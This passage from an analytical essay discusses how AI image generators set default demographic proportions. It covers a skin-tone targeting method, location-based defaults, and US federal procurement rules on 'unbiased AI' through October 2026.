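| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

An error of 0.129 corresponds to a split such as 59%, 33% and 8%, and an error of 0.030 to one such as 46%, 33% and 21%. (Some of the published numbers don't fit together. For Realistic Vision's high-status jobs, the shares reported in the text imply an error of at least 0.227 with ordinary prompts, but the reported error is 0.179.)

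For occupations, the declared target was equal shares of racial groups, but the classifier measured skin tone, so these errors do not show how closely the pictures met the target. Nizam and Davis chose skin tone because nobody can reliably read race from appearance. Prompts without usable statistics gave a more direct test, because their target was a mix of skin types. For prompts about people suspected or convicted of crimes, the share of each of the six skin types was within two percentage points of the 16.7% target.

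They did not test real proportions alone. One setting was halfway between equal shares and the language model's figures, and for high-status jobs it gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin. Another setting used a deliberately extreme target of 80% Black people. In that test, 43 of 50 pictures showed the darkest of the six skin types and none showed either of the next two. The generator followed the request but drew Black people with almost no variation in skin tone.

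Separate prompts for each group worked better than some earlier methods. EntiGen, one of those earlier methods, made 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs dark-skinned, against a target of one-third. Its average error was 0.378, worse than the 0.129 with no intervention. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which seldom mention light skin, so the words "dark skin" affect a generator much more strongly than "light skin" does. Captions that mention gender mainly when it is unusual cause a similar problem.

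The method needs a large set of pictures because the software rounds the number for each group. With the example figures for doctors, a request for one picture would always produce a white doctor. A request for four would always produce two white doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the "other" group and no Black doctors. Choosing each picture's group at random, using the target shares as probabilities, would avoid this, though small sets would then miss the target by chance.

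Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use the tool to set targets that exclude groups. They present it as a way to make a choice visible, not as a guarantee that the choice is fair. Users can already exclude people by naming an attribute in every prompt. An organization that set an exclusionary target for all its staff would exclude people on a larger scale, but it would also leave a record of the target that others could inspect.

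### Defaults that follow the user's location

OpenAI eventually aims to fit its defaults to each user's location, which is another way to vary the target. In its March 2025 addendum, the company did not specify whether "location" meant country or city, which statistics it would use, or when it would make the change. In the meantime, it suggested that users turn to personalization settings or name attributes in their prompts.

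Setting proportions by the user's location is appealing for a product with users all over the world, because a single worldwide mix of ethnicities would look wrong in most places, and so would a US mix. It also requires no effort from the user, unlike declaring a target.

But a local default could conflict with another aim in the same document, which is to show a relevant range of people instead of only the most common demographics. A default that matched the population would show almost nobody from other ethnic groups in a place where nearly all residents belong to one. It would also show few women doctors where few women practice medicine, even to girls who might want to become doctors. OpenAI mentions balancing authenticity, user preferences and inclusivity, but doesn't say which should take priority.

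Location is also a poor guide to what an individual wants. The participants in Richter and colleagues' study all lived in one country but disagreed widely. The developer would still make most of the decisions, because it would pick the area, the categories and the source of the figures.

### What the US government requires

The US federal government has intervened mainly as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order condemns, among other practices, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, which matches the complaints about Gemini.

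The order requires agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

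The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It does not regulate what those companies sell to anyone else, and it says the government should be hesitant to do so. A company might still change its product for all customers to avoid maintaining a separate government version.

Neither principle sets a proportion for "a doctor". Truth-seeking may not apply, because the prompt does not ask for facts. Neutrality depends on what the developer intended. Women are 43.6% of US doctors. On a plain reading, a hidden rule that made half of all generated doctors women might violate neutrality, while an untouched default that showed 1% women probably would not, even though half is much closer to the real share. A hidden rule that aimed at exactly 43.6% would also be a deliberate adjustment, and the order does not make clear whether it would count as ideological.

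Image generators are at the edge of the order's scope, because the order defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses. In guidance dated 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies buying image, voice or multimodal generators to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request.

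The guidance is firmer for language models. New contracts must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. None of the required documents has to include a demographic count of the people a generator shows, so an agency could follow the guidance without learning anything about default demographics. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

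In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is also a problem with OpenAI's demographic counts.

### How the rules stood in October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central federal purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. Its June draft made the unbiased-AI duties stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

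The final version is much weaker on this point. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

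The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products that handle government data and have a language model as a material feature. The clause could therefore cover an image generator inside a chatbot, but may not cover a stand-alone one.

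The Defense Department has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates for both principles. Military buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

Critics of the GSA clause worry about who decides what counts as ideological. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she supports testing models for bias but does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears an agency could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose content it dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. Jessica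 Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts because she considers the original requirement unworkable.

Default demographics illustrate the difficulty. Someone who thinks equal shares are an ideological distortion and someone who thinks discrimination produced the existing workforce will disagree about which picture is neutral. An official applying the clause to pictures of doctors would have to take a side or judge only whether the vendor had disclosed its choice.

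### Central choice or individual choice

The best argument for central choice is that no single user sees or controls the combined effect of many pictures. If every participant in Richter and colleagues' study had set a personal target for CEOs, women would have made up about a third of all the CEOs pictured, whether or not anyone thought that was a good result. A developer can see the combined effect and correct it, and outsiders can hold one company responsible more easily than millions of users.

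Choosing the proportions centrally can also protect people who appear in pictures but do not write the prompts. They might need this protection if, for example, users wanted pictures of thieves to match their beliefs about ethnicity. Richter and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to keep some limits even in a system that otherwise follows its users.

One argument for letting users choose is that the person making a picture usually knows its purpose, and the developer does not. When the choice is made centrally, a mistake also affects everyone at once, as happened with Gemini. A government's rule can change with the next administration, even though nothing about doctors or nurses has changed.

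Both sides of this argument underrate how well placed deploying organizations are to choose the proportions. A hospital knows whether its pictures are for recruitment or for patients, and it can set a target once instead of relying on each employee to remember. Vought's guidance lists customizable system instructions among the controls that agencies may ask vendors about, so federal purchasing already takes account of the technical means to set such targets. The drawback is self-interest, since a company with few women engineers may prefer a brochure that shows many.

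Prompts that don't specify demographics still need a default. It makes sense for the developer to set it, for deployers to change it for a known purpose, and for an explicit request to override both, except where limits protect third parties. This works only if people can find out what the default is meant to be. Richter and colleagues ask for this kind of openness, and under the executive order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specification or evaluation. For "a doctor", a useful disclosure would give the intended share of women, the population it is based on, and the share the generator actually produces.
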